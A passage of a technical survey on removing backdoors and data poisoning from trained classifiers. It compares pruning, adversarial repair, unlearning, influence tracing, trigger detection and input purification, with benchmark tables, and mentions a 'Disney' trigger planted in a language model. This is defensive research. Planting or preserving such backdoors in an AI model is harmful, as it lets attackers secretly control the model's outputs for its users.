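The inner step holds the weights fixed and searches for the δ that causes the largest loss. The outer step then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the correct label despite δ, while the first term keeps it accurate on unaltered inputs. If the owner does not know the target class, the search can use the whole clean set and accept any wrong label.

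A backdoor is a shortcut from almost any input to the target class, so the search has a good chance of finding a change that uses it. But ordinary networks also have weaknesses to small perturbations unrelated to poisoning. If the search finds those instead, the training can reduce accuracy and leave the backdoor in place.

### Results on a common benchmark

Zhu and colleagues compared repair methods on ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10. They took the attacks from BackdoorBench, a public benchmark, and gave the defences 5% of the training data as a clean set. Six of the eight attacks poisoned 10% of the training data. The other two, SIG and Narcissus, are clean-label attacks that poisoned 2.5% and 0.05%. The table gives results in per cent, with averages over all eight attacks:

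| Repair | Average clean accuracy | Average attack success | BadNets | SIG | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Neural Cleanse (reconstructs the trigger) | 89.2 | 28.1 | 1.4 | 99.6 | 80.9 |
| ANP (pruning) | 85.8 | 15.3 | 0.2 | 12.0 | 97.5 |
| CLP (pruning without data) | 70.4 | 55.1 | 6.1 | 99.7 | 52.8 |
| I-BAU (adversarial) | 86.8 | 33.8 | 1.5 | 93.6 | 99.7 |
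| SAU (adversarial) | 83.8 | 10.0 | 2.4 | 35.2 | 10.3 |

Every method in the table works against BadNets, the oldest attack, so success against BadNets alone is weak evidence for a defence. The averages also hide severe failures. ANP kept the attack success rate at or below 12% for seven attacks but did almost nothing against Narcissus, which had poisoned just 25 pictures. An owner does not know which attack to expect, so a method's worst result matters more than its average.

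Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to overlap between the backdoor and the ordinary task. Clean-label attacks tie the trigger to real features of the target class, so the same units and weights serve both. Refool, an attack that uses reflections as triggers, is similarly hard to remove. After pruning with CLP, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time, and clean accuracy fell to 24%.

### Penalising movement towards the target class

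In the method Amula and colleagues presented at the 2025 ICCV computer-vision conference, the owner averages the late-layer activations of clean examples from each class *c* to get a prototype, P(c). If *t* is the target class, the vector V(c) = P(t) − P(c) points from an ordinary class to the target. The owner can calculate this vector without the trigger, and Amula and colleagues found that its direction closely matches the one in which a real trigger shifts the activations of inputs.

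During fine-tuning, the method adds a penalty to the usual loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ · cos(g, V(c))

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and *g* is the gradient of ‖f(x) − P(c)‖², the squared distance between an example's activations f(x) and the prototype of its class. With respect to the activations, this gradient is 2(f(x) − P(c)), which points from the prototype to the example. The cosine is therefore large when an example lies on the target's side of its own class, and training pushes it back. The basic version gets the target class from Neural Cleanse, and another version works without it.

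The tests used poisoning rates of 1% and clean sets of about 5%. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent:

| Dataset and trigger | Before repair | Fine-tuning | Prototype-guided repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 92.3 / 88.9 | 92.7 / 8.4 | 90.7 / 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Trojan | 93.0 / 100 | 93.3 / 99.9 | 83.6 / 6.8 |
| Traffic signs, BadNets | 96.6 / 83.9 | 98.0 / 51.8 | 97.3 / 0.0 |
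| Faces, tattoo | 78.4 / 72.1 | 92.3 / 31.9 | 86.5 / 2.4 |
| Faces, sunglasses | 93.3 / 86.2 | 98.3 / 74.5 | 71.7 / 5.0 |
| TinyImageNet, BadNets | 57.1 / 94.9 | 58.1 / 89.1 | 48.5 / 18.4 |

Tattoos and sunglasses are semantic triggers, which are real objects that fit naturally into the picture. They are hard to reconstruct as a small pattern of pixels, which may explain why a method that needs only a direction does well against them. However, the repair lowered accuracy by more than 21 points with the sunglasses trigger. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the three attacks tested still succeeded 14% to 21% of the time after the repair, and accuracy fell by 9 to 16 points.

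### Malware classifiers

Image benchmarks say little about a security product, where the attacker wants malware to pass as harmless. Nguyen and colleagues developed PBP, short for post-training backdoor purification, for this case. It works in two phases:

1. The owner trains a new network from scratch on the clean set and forces the means and variances of its activations to match those stored in the suspect model. Those stored values still reflect the poisoned training data. The units with the largest gradients during this training become the suspects.
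2. The owner adds random noise to the suspect model's weights and fine-tunes it on the clean set. In every other round, an additional update reverses the usual direction of change for the suspect units.

Nguyen and colleagues tested PBP on two datasets. In EMBER, a collection of Windows programs, the trigger worked on any malware. In a set of Android apps from AndroZoo, it protected only one malware family. The clean set was 10% of the training data. Each cell again gives clean accuracy and attack success rate, in per cent:

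| Dataset and share poisoned | Before repair | Fine-tuning | PBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, 0.5% | 99.0 / 99.2 | 99.1 / 99.5 | 96.6 / 17.8 |
| EMBER, 5% | 99.0 / 99.4 | 99.1 / 99.9 | 96.4 / 17.6 |
| AndroZoo, 0.5% | 98.5 / 82.9 | 98.6 / 81.5 | 96.8 / 3.8 |
| AndroZoo, 1% | 98.6 / 99.9 | 98.7 / 100 | 96.9 / 13.3 |
| AndroZoo, 5% | 98.6 / 99.7 | 98.6 / 100 | 96.9 / 0.9 |

The attack success rate fell from 100% to "almost 0%", as the paper's summary states, only in some of the tests on the family-specific attack. On EMBER, at least 15% of triggered malware still went undetected. The repair also more than tripled the EMBER error rate, from 1.0% to 3.4%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to harmless programs that the repaired model flags as malware. Another 20 passes over the clean set recovered part of the loss. For AndroZoo at 0.5% poisoning, accuracy rose to 98.2%, but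 the attack success rate also rose slightly, to 5.7%.

The EMBER attack uses an unusual trigger, made up of feature values that already make a program look harmless. As a result, even a model trained on clean data misclassified almost 90% of the triggered malware, so cleaning the data and retraining would have left most of this vulnerability in place. PBP reduced it well below the level of a clean model.

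### The TrojAI mitigation tests

The TrojAI programme scored repairs with a single measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in attack success rate ÷ original attack success rate) × (clean accuracy after ÷ clean accuracy before)

A repair gets a score of 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) if it removes 90% of the attack's success and keeps 90% of the accuracy. If the model had no backdoor, the first factor is set to 1, so the score depends only on the accuracy kept. The score is therefore useful to an owner who is not sure whether the model is poisoned.

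Reese and colleagues tested simple weight pruning on image classifiers and report a fidelity of 0.52. After pruning, the backdoored models had an attack success rate of 24% and a clean accuracy of 71%. Clean accuracy was even lower, at 51%, in pruned models that had never had a backdoor, so pruning as a precaution can severely damage a healthy classifier.

The best method in that comparison, PSMA, does not change the weights. A second network compares the activations for each query with those for a set of reference examples, then corrects the query's activations before the model answers. PSMA reduced the attack success rate to 7% and kept clean accuracy at 96% or more. Reese and colleagues give its fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. However, to train such a network, the owner needs a collection of other models, some with known backdoors. The TrojAI team used 288 street-sign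 classifiers, half of them backdoored.

Reese and colleagues caution that most mitigation methods rely on rules of thumb that vary between tasks and can fail against an adaptive attacker. They consider complete removal still unsolved and recommend combining filtering of incoming queries with correction of the model.

### Smaller or different clean sets

PBP still worked against the family-specific Android attack when the clean set shrank from 10% to 1% of the training data, or 983 apps. A rival fine-tuning method had done well with 10%, but with 1% the attack's success rate stayed at almost 100% in the worst case. PBP's results also varied more from run to run with small clean sets. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this variation depends on which malware families are in the clean set, since harmless features that resemble the trigger can help the model retain the backdoor.

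The clean set did not have to resemble the training data closely. PBP worked with one harmless app for every 25 malicious ones, although the full dataset has about nine harmless apps for each malicious one. It also worked when the clean set covered about a tenth of the malware families. The clean set could also be made up of examples the model had already seen in training.

A change of subject matter does more harm. In a separate TrojAI test of PSMA with 300 reference pictures, replacing pictures from the model's own domain with others raised the attack success rate from 18% to 29% and lowered clean accuracy from 97% to about 90%. Poisoning five of the 300 pictures raised the success rate to 26%, although training the correcting network with such contamination held it to 20%. PSMA corrects activations, so these figures may not carry over to fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the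 owner can verify every clean example, and leave the effect of a poisoned clean set to future work.

Owners in some fields will struggle to obtain even a small clean dataset. Reese and colleagues point out that ordinary photographs are cheap to collect, but medical images and other specialised data can be expensive. One TrojAI method, ETF-FT, replaces the final layer with a fixed symmetrical one and fine-tunes the rest. This eases the problem because the method can work with data from outside the original training set.

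### Backdoors that survive a repair

A model with a low attack success rate no longer responds to the trigger as the attacker intended, but its weights may still retain what they learned from the poison. Zhu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could bring the backdoor back after a repair. In one test the attacker had some influence over later training, and in the other the attacker could only send queries. Clean models largely resist the first kind of attack, so its success on repaired models suggests that part of the original backdoor remained.

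The table gives averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The last row is an ideal case in which the defender has the real trigger and trains the model on triggered pictures with correct labels.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success after repair | After later training | Through queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 97.0 | – | – |
| ANP | 86.3 | 17.1 | 51.4 | 45.0 |
| SAU | 84.4 | 10.8 | 77.7 | 45.7 |
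| PAM (an earlier remedy) | 83.1 | 12.9 | 45.2 | 30.7 |
| BI-BAU (the new remedy) | 84.2 | 3.9 | 12.5 | 5.8 |
| Ideal case | 87.4 | 0.4 | 10.0 | 1.5 |

SAU is the clearest example of this danger. It cut the success rate of the BadNets attack to 3%, which most owners would accept, but the first kind of reactivation raised it to 97%.

To explain what a complete repair would require, Zhu and colleagues compare the repaired model with a clean one. The two must give the same outputs on clean inputs and also on triggered inputs. Let θ(c) be the weights of the clean model, θ(b) those of the backdoored model and θ(u) those after repair. If outputs change in proportion to small changes in the weights, a simplification that holds for very wide networks, the ideal repair satisfies

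θ(u) − θ(b) = −(θ(b) − θ(c))

The repair reverses the change that the poison made to the weights. If that change had no effect on clean inputs, reversing it does not reduce accuracy. But if the backdoor and the ordinary task overlap, the owner cannot remove the backdoor without disturbing the ordinary task.

The owner does not know θ(c), so BI-BAU pursues this goal indirectly. This adversarial repair method searches for altered inputs that the backdoored model assigns to the target class but a clean model would still label correctly. Such inputs should resemble those containing the real trigger. BI-BAU uses the model under repair in place of the missing clean model and alternates between updating the altered inputs and updating the weights. One added term discourages changes to weights that matter for clean examples, and another encourages changes to weights that matter for the altered inputs.

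An experiment with four attacks measured the effects of these additions separately. Plain adversarial training left an attack success rate of 5.3%, which rose to 65.7% after later training. Adding only the terms aimed at the backdoor kept the success rate after later training to 6.8%, but lowered clean accuracy from 85.1% to 80.8%. When the terms that protect clean accuracy were also added, accuracy recovered to 84.2% and the success rate after later training was 5.5%.

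After repair with BI-BAU on TinyImageNet, later training restored the SIG backdoor to a 97% success rate, and average clean accuracy fell from 47.8% to 36.3%. A version given the target class held SIG to 66% but reduced accuracy further. Against attacks that Zhu and colleagues designed to blend the backdoor with ordinary features, BI-BAU kept success rates low, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 92.4% to 74.8%. They also chose some settings according to the type of attack, which a real owner would not know.

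The owner can't rely on looking inside the model either. Zhu and colleagues calculated a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the backdoor remained in the activations. For BadNets, the score was 0.17 after SAU and 0.15 after BI-BAU, yet later training restored the backdoor to 97% in one case and only 4% in the other. Calculating the score also requires triggered inputs and a clean model for comparison, and an owner who had that clean model could deploy it instead.

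### Poisoning without a trigger

These repairs depend on the model handling clean inputs differently from triggered ones. Pruning needs units that are used mainly for the trigger, adversarial repair needs a small input change that activates the backdoor, and the prototype method needs a direction towards a target class. If an attacker has flipped labels throughout the data or poisoned one subpopulation, the model makes its mistakes on unaltered inputs, and the shifted class boundary depends on the same units and weights as correct decisions. The poor results against SIG and Narcissus, where this overlap is only partial, suggest that such poisoning would be much harder to repair, but none of the benchmarks above tested it.

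*Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) gives more direct evidence of the difference. In its experiments, a model was trained on a dataset and then trained further without one part of it. When that part contained a backdoor, the model forgot it quickly, because the backdoor examples conflicted with the remaining data. When the part consisted of ordinary examples, accuracy on them fell only slightly, because they shared general information with the rest. Fine-tuning failed on malware, by contrast, but there the clean set was much smaller than the original dataset and the attackers had fitted the trigger to the data. The slow forgetting of ordinary examples matters more for diffuse poisoning, because fine-tuning has little to correct when the poisoned examples are mostly consistent with the clean data.

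Fine-tuning can still help if the clean set covers the damaged region. Kim and colleagues greatly reduced a face classifier's errors for dark-skinned women by retraining two layers on a small, balanced set of pictures. Damage from a subpopulation attack is harder to cover because a small clean set may contain only a few examples from the targeted group. If the attack targets a single photograph, the clean set may contain nothing similar to it. To undo such damage without a much larger clean set, the owner needs to know which training examples caused it.

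## Removing the influence of poisoned examples that have been found

An owner who still has the training data can sometimes find poisoned examples through a tip-off, a manual check of random samples or a filter. Machine unlearning then updates the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen those examples. Researchers first developed unlearning so that companies could honour requests to delete personal data without retraining their models.

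### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning gives the same result as running the original training procedure on the remaining data. The simplest way to do this is to retrain from scratch, which the owner wanted to avoid. Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights to get close to that result with less computation.

"Close" can have a precise meaning. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, use a definition called certified removal. Let *A* be the training procedure, *M* the unlearning procedure, *D* the dataset and *z* the example to delete. Both procedures involve some randomness. Certified removal requires that, for every set *T* of possible models,

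P(M(D, z, A(D)) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D without z) ∈ T) + δ

and that the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome is more than about 11% likelier after unlearning than after retraining, or the other way round. Such guarantees exist mainly for linear and similarly simple models. The methods for deep networks usually have none, so an owner has to rely on experiments.

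### How the methods change the weights

Continued training fine-tunes the classifier on the remaining training data instead of on a small clean set. It relies on networks' tendency to lose what they learned from examples that no longer appear.

Gradient ascent uses only the flagged examples. It reverses ordinary training by moving the weights in the direction that raises the model's error on those examples. The error has no upper limit, so too many steps can ruin the model. Some methods therefore also train on the remaining examples. SCRUB, for example, alternates between pushing the model away from its original answers on the flagged examples and keeping it close to its original answers on the rest.

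Selective synaptic dampening involves no further training. It first estimates how important each weight is to a set of examples, using the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. Let F be a weight's importance for the flagged examples and G its importance for the whole training set. The method leaves the weight alone if F ≤ kG, where k is a threshold that the owner chooses. Otherwise,

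new weight = old weight × min(λG/F, 1)

where λ controls the strength. With k = 10 and λ = 1, a weight that matters 5 times as much to the flagged examples stays as it is, and one that matters 100 times as much shrinks to a hundredth of its value.

### Results when every poisoned example is known

Unlearning is easiest when the owner has found all the poisoned examples. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025, revised January 2026), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues gave eight unlearning methods a complete list of these examples. They allowed each method up to 10% of the computation used for the original training, because a method that needs nearly as much computation as retraining has little purpose.

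In one test, an indiscriminate attack lowered the overall accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier. A model retrained without the poison reached 89.24%. The table shows accuracy in per cent after unlearning with the largest budget:

| Share poisoned | Before unlearning | Continued training | Continued training, last three layers only | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 81.67 | 87.71 | 71.20 | 85.48 |
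| 2% | 77.20 | 87.57 | 72.69 | 85.45 |
| 2.5% | 69.62 | 86.69 | 63.80 | 84.15 |

Continued training recovered 87% of the lost accuracy in the worst case, mostly in the first fifth of the budget. Training only the last three layers made the model worse, which suggests that much of the damage was in the earlier layers. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB completely fails against indiscriminate poisoning, but in their own figures it recovers most of the loss. The attack was artificial because they let it change pixels without limit.

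Continued training was much less effective against attacks with a narrower aim. One type of attack used gradient matching to poison 1.5% of the training pictures so that the classifier would mislabel a single photograph. Continued training kept overall accuracy high but usually left the attack in place. Gradient ascent removed some of the effect but lowered accuracy by well over 10 points. The researchers also planted a backdoor triggered by the word "Disney" in a language model that judged film reviews, and no method removed it completely. No method worked against every type of attack, and success on pictures did not predict success on text.

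Pawelczyk and colleagues also devised a test for traces that do no visible harm. They added random noise to 750 training pictures, recorded it, and then measured how closely each picture's noise matched the model's gradient with respect to the original picture. If the model retains no trace of the noise, these scores average zero. The average had a magnitude of 0.35 before unlearning and still 0.23 after continued training with added noise. Most of the methods had appeared to work on a standard privacy test, which checks whether the model's error on an example is suspiciously low. Passing that test is therefore poor evidence that the poison is gone.

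### Why poison is hard to unlearn

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary examples do, so a method with a small budget cannot fully reverse the change. To test this, they trained a simple linear classifier on the features of a CIFAR-10 network, with and without 384 poisoned examples. Leaving out the poisoned examples changed the weights much more than leaving out 384 ordinary ones.

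The other explanation is that training on clean examples may be unable to move the weights in the direction needed to undo the poison. In linear regression, the prediction is w·x, and the gradient of the squared error on an example (x, y) is 2(w·x − y)x, which is a multiple of the input x. Training on clean examples can therefore move the weights only along combinations of clean inputs. If the poison moved the weights at right angles to all of those inputs, further training on clean data will never reverse the change. In an artificial regression task, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that the gradients from clean examples were almost at right angles to the change needed to undo the poison, but not to the change needed to undo a group of clean examples with the same total effect.

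Both experiments used models much simpler than a deep network, so they make the explanations plausible but don't prove them. If the second explanation is right, a method has to use the poisoned examples themselves, so the owner has to find them first.

### Results when only some of the poison is known

A realistic search will miss some of the poisoned examples. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) focus on this problem in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. They define the flagged fraction α as the share of poisoned examples that have been flagged, and ask how large α has to be for a method to work. Retraining without the flagged examples is the ideal result for privacy but not for poisoning, because the new model learns again from the unflagged poisoned examples still in the data.

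Goel and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10's training data, or 500 pictures, with a BadNets backdoor. Deleting the flagged pictures and retraining from scratch brought no improvement on triggered pictures until the owner had flagged about 80% of the poison. At that point 100 poisoned pictures remain, or 0.2% of the data. The researchers saw similar trends when they poisoned only 0.2% from the start, so 100 pictures are enough to plant the backdoor. An owner who finds and deletes 300 of the 500, then retrains from scratch, would still have a backdoored model.

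Dampening worked when only 10% of the poison was flagged. It never trains on the contaminated data, so it cannot relearn the trigger. The 450 unflagged pictures also have little effect on its estimate of which weights matter to the whole dataset, because they are less than 1% of the pictures it averages over. However, dampening lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 8.94 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.25 points on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

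Goel and colleagues then tested confusion between two classes, which an attacker or a careless labeller could cause. They relabelled half the cats in CIFAR-10 as dogs and half the dogs as cats, which changed 10% of the training data. Dampening failed completely, while retraining improved steadily as more of the mislabelled examples were flagged.

The difference comes from how much the corrupted examples have in common. All the backdoored pictures share one small pattern and one label, so a network can learn the rule from a few of them and apply it to any new picture. Removing most of the examples leaves the rule intact, but the rule depends on a small number of weights that can be identified and dampened. In the backdoored model, some weights were about 800 times as important to the flagged examples as to the rest. With cats and dogs, the ratio never reached 200. Mislabelled cats share no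 pattern of this kind, so there is no separate set of weights to shrink, and the same is true of other poisoning without a trigger. Each mislabelled picture shifts the boundary between the classes only slightly, so removing each one helps a little.

When there are only two classes, moving a model away from a wrong label moves it towards the right one. For this reason, SCRUB needed a much smaller share of the poisoned examples to be flagged to remove a backdoor on a set of medical scans labelled for the presence of cancer than it did on CIFAR-10.

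These results assume that the flagged examples are a random sample of the poisoned ones and that no clean examples were flagged. Manually checking randomly chosen data can produce such a random sample, but a filter that catches only the most obvious examples may not.

### Newer methods for partial knowledge

*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) reduces the damage that dampening does by making extreme importance estimates rarer and using a better rule for when to stop. It dampens more and more weights until the model gives the attacker's label to only about a fifth as many flagged examples as before. It does not aim for zero, because some triggered pictures really belong to the target class. An owner cannot rely on accuracy on the training data to decide when to stop, because a successful repair lowers that accuracy by making the model disagree with the labels of the unflagged poison.

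Potion restored 93.7% of the accuracy on triggered pictures that retraining without any of the poison would give, averaged over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three amounts of poison, and flagged fractions from 10% to 100%. The earlier form of dampening restored 83.4%, and retraining without the flagged examples restored only 40.7%. Potion lost an average of 1.4 points of ordinary accuracy, compared with 5.7 for the earlier dampening. With a single flagged example, Potion reached 68%, compared with 18% for the untreated model, although the results varied widely.

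Potion depends on the poison being concentrated in a few weights, so it does not help with scattered errors. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, set out to cover both cases. REM works in four steps:

1. It adds new, untrained units to each layer of the network.
2. It pushes the original part of the network away from the labels of the flagged examples, which also harms its ordinary accuracy.
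3. It restores that accuracy by training on the whole dataset, poison included. All the flagged examples pass through the same small set of new units, so that these units absorb the corruption, while every other example uses its own random selection of them.
4. It deletes the new units.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted examples, averaged over flagged fractions from 10% to 100% and three kinds of corruption (random wrong labels, two confused classes and a backdoor). The middle column shows how often the model gives the true label for corrupted inputs. All figures are percentages.

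| Method | Correct on corrupted inputs | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 89.9 |
| Retraining without flagged examples | 53.6 | 90.5 |
| SCRUB | 47.1 | 90.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0 | 87.0 |
| Potion | 49.4 | 53.1 |
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 |

Potion's average is poor because it destroyed the model's ordinary accuracy when the labels were random or confused. Using Potion is therefore a large risk for an owner who does not know what kind of corruption is present. REM avoided such collapses with the same settings throughout, including on a second dataset with a different type of network. But the experiments used small images and a simple visible trigger, and none included a clean-label attack.

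*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) states that existing methods degrade rapidly when the owner has flagged less than 80% of the poison. That is true of retraining and continued training against a backdoor, but too broad for Potion and REM. The quality of the search for poison also matters. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes a method for text classifiers that filters for likely poison, estimates the trigger from what it finds, and trains on pairs of texts with and without that trigger. The tests measured only the whole process, so they do not show how well the repair would work if the filter missed more of the poison.

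### When the training data is gone

All these methods need at least some of the original poisoned examples. An owner without them may still know what the corruption looks like, for instance because users have reported a trigger. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, use this knowledge to create substitutes. The owner collects a small set of new pictures, pastes the trigger onto them and gives them the attacker's label. Fine-tuning the model on this set strengthens the backdoor and shows in which direction it lies. The owner then moves the weights the opposite way:

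repaired weights = w − c(w′ − w)

where w is the suspect model's weights, w′ is the weights after fine-tuning, and c is the smallest multiple that brings the attack success rate on the substitutes down to 1%.

Mozafari and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a large pre-trained image network, with 1,000 substitute pictures. They scored each result by multiplying clean accuracy by the share of triggered pictures that the model did not give the attacker's label. The method averaged 90.3%, close to the 94.5% of a model trained without poison, while Potion scored 54.5% with the same substitutes. When the corruption was wrong labels, the method recovered 69% of the lost accuracy in CLIP but only 35% in networks trained from random weights. They attribute the difference to pre-training, which seems to keep the directions of the clean task and the corruption further apart.

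### Tracing the poison from one observed error

People often discover an attack through an error it causes, such as when the classifier labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from one such error and traces it back to the training examples that caused it.

They use influence functions, which estimate how a training example affects the model's error on a particular test input. For a training example *z* and a test input *t*, the influence is

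Infl(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The matrix describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and so how far the weights would move if *z* counted for more. On its own, this score often picks out the wrong examples in deep networks.

Li and colleagues therefore measure how the score changes when they blur, rotate or recolour the misclassified picture and pair it with a random label, which breaks its link to the poison. The influence of poisoned examples then drops sharply, while that of clean examples changes little or in no consistent direction. The method repeats this with many alterations and flags the examples whose score falls below a threshold in nearly all of them.

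They tested it on a BadNets patch, a faint pattern spread over the whole picture (the "frequency trigger"), and gradient matching. In all six cases, retraining without the flagged examples cut the attack success rate to below 5%. The best rival methods managed this in three. The last column is an estimate that follows from the other figures:

| Dataset and attack | Poisoned examples | Share found | Share of flagged examples that were poisoned | Clean examples lost |
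|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 500 | 100% | 13.3% | 3,300 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient matching | 500 | 19.4% | 3.3% | 2,800 |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 500 | 99.1% | 17.6% | 2,300 |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 125 | 100% | 2.9% | 4,200 |
| CIFAR-100, gradient matching | 125 | 62.4% | 2.1% | 3,600 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 350 | 96.9% | 37.3% | 600 |

Most of the flagged examples were clean, but the owner can do without a few thousand examples out of 50,000. More observed errors make the search more precise. For a BadNets attack on larger photographs, 49% of the flagged examples were poisoned when the search used one error, and 67% when it used ten.

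The fraction of the poison that a method finds does not always predict whether removing it will stop the attack. In the gradient-matching attack on CIFAR-10, influence tracing found only 19.4% of the poisoned pictures, but removing them ended the attack, while removing the other 80.6% instead left it working every time. Only a few of the poisoned pictures did the harm, and influence tracing had found them. With the frequency trigger, the owner had to remove nearly all of the poisoned examples. The 80% threshold of Goel and colleagues therefore applies to a random sample of one kind of backdoor, and other attacks can require finding much more or much less of the poison.

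Li and colleagues also compared ways of unlearning the flagged examples. Continued training removed the attacks about as well as retraining did. Dampening and SCRUB also removed the attacks but lost much more accuracy, because they treated thousands of clean examples as poison. Continued training worked against gradient matching in this study, but Pawelczyk and colleagues found that it failed even when all the poison was known. Different training settings and the strict limit on computation that Pawelczyk and colleagues imposed may explain the conflict. An owner who tries continued training should check whether the classifier still makes the original error.

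That error is also the best starting point for the search. When Li and colleagues started from a known poisoned training picture instead, the gradient-matching attack on CIFAR-10 still worked. Owners should therefore keep inputs that their classifier gets wrong in suspicious ways. If they have only verified poisoned examples, they can give these to a data filter such as *SAGE* to look for the rest.

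### Planning for deletion before training

An owner can make exact unlearning take less computation by preparing for it. *Unlearning-Enhanced Website Fingerprinting Attack* (2025) gives the example of SISA, a form of sharded training. The owner splits the data into separate shards, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Within a shard, training adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice. To delete an example, the owner returns to the copy saved before that example's slice and retrains that model from there without the example. The other models need no change because they were not trained on it.

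With 20 shards, deleting one example requires at most 5% of the original training. But poison rarely consists of one example. If *k* flagged examples are spread at random over *S* shards, the expected share of shards that need retraining is

1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ

If the training data is split at random into 20 shards, with one model trained on each, deleting 10 flagged examples means retraining 40% of the models on average, and deleting 100 means retraining more than 99%. Deleting the 500 pictures of a typical CIFAR-10 backdoor would mean retraining every model. Sharding saves more if the owner keeps each supplier's data in a single shard, because dropping a bad supplier then affects only one model. Each model learns from less data, which can lower accuracy. Like any exact method, sharding removes only the examples the owner has flagged.

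Certified removal needs preparation too, because the training procedure has to add random noise that hides small errors in later updates. Each deletion then takes one step, which is about a thousand times faster than retraining. The procedure keeps a running upper bound on the accumulated error and retrains from scratch when the bound exceeds a threshold. Marchant and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this rule by slightly altering training examples so that removing them pushes the bound over the threshold and forces full retraining.

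## Correcting predictions one query at a time

An owner who has neither the training data nor access to the weights can still act on each query as it arrives. Some defences reject inputs that seem to carry a trigger. Others try to destroy the trigger before the input reaches the model, or work out the answer from the model's predictions on other inputs. Like any wrapper, these defences leave the backdoor in the weights.

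### Detecting a trigger by mixing pictures

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, used a backdoor's main strength, a trigger that works on almost any input, to detect it. In their introductory example, a small square made a backdoored handwritten-digit classifier predict "7" 99.86% of the time. When they blended an ordinary 8 with pictures of other digits, the predictions varied with the digit mixed in, but when the 8 carried the square, the model predicted "7" for every blend.

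The detector works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the incoming picture and blend each with a different picture from a small clean set.
2. Run the model on all the blends and measure how much its predictions vary.
3. Reject the input if they vary too little.

The measure of variation is entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of class *i*. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and about 3.3 when ten classes are equally likely. The detector needs only the model's output probabilities, and the size of the trigger makes little difference to it.

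Gao and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector rejected 1% of clean inputs. It then missed less than 1% of triggered inputs overall, across handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. In some tests it made no errors of either kind. But in a service that receives a million clean queries a day, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would reject 10,000 of them. If another 100 queries carried a trigger, about 99% of the rejected inputs would be harmless.

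STRIP fails if blending destroys the trigger or if the trigger works only on certain inputs. In a test with 20 pictures, *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) found that STRIP missed every picture carrying an invisible trigger. STRIP is also a poor fit for poisoning without a trigger, because a misclassified member of a targeted subpopulation has no pattern that would control the predictions on the blended images.

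### Destroying the trigger before the model sees it

A rejected input gets no answer, which is a problem for something like a car's camera system. Purification instead tries to make the input safe by damaging it enough to break the trigger, for example by blurring the picture, and then reconstructing the ordinary content. Many recent methods reconstruct it with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones.

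Light damage to the picture may leave the trigger working, while heavy damage removes details that the classifier needs. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by recording what the picture shows before blurring it. A separate tagging model produces a list of tags and a more detailed numerical description, and both guide the reconstruction. In one example, a trigger made a classifier label a church as a dog, but the tags still included "church", "tower" and "spire", and none referred to a dog. The owner has to trust the tagging model, since a backdoor in it could corrupt the reconstruction.

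Yu and colleagues compared six purifiers against five attacks, each of which poisoned 5% of the training data. The table shows their results on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. All figures except the times are percentages, and the worst result for BDMAE is derived from its average.

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Triggered inputs classified correctly | Average attack success | Worst attack success | Seconds per picture |
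|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 18.8 | 89.9 | 99.8 | – |
| ShrinkPad (rescales the picture) | 77.8 | 58.5 | 20.3 | 85.3 | 0.005 |
| BDMAE (replaces suspicious regions) | 80.7 | 44.8 | 35.7 | 98.4 | 0.21 |
| ZIP (diffusion) | 81.3 | 78.8 | 6.6 | 15.8 | 1.04 |
| DataElixir (diffusion) | 86.3 | 55.7 | 34.4 | 96.7 | 15.3 |
| SampDetox (diffusion) | 85.7 | 59.1 | 29.4 | 97.7 | 12.2 |
| SemPurify (guided diffusion) | 83.7 | 82.6 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 0.51 |

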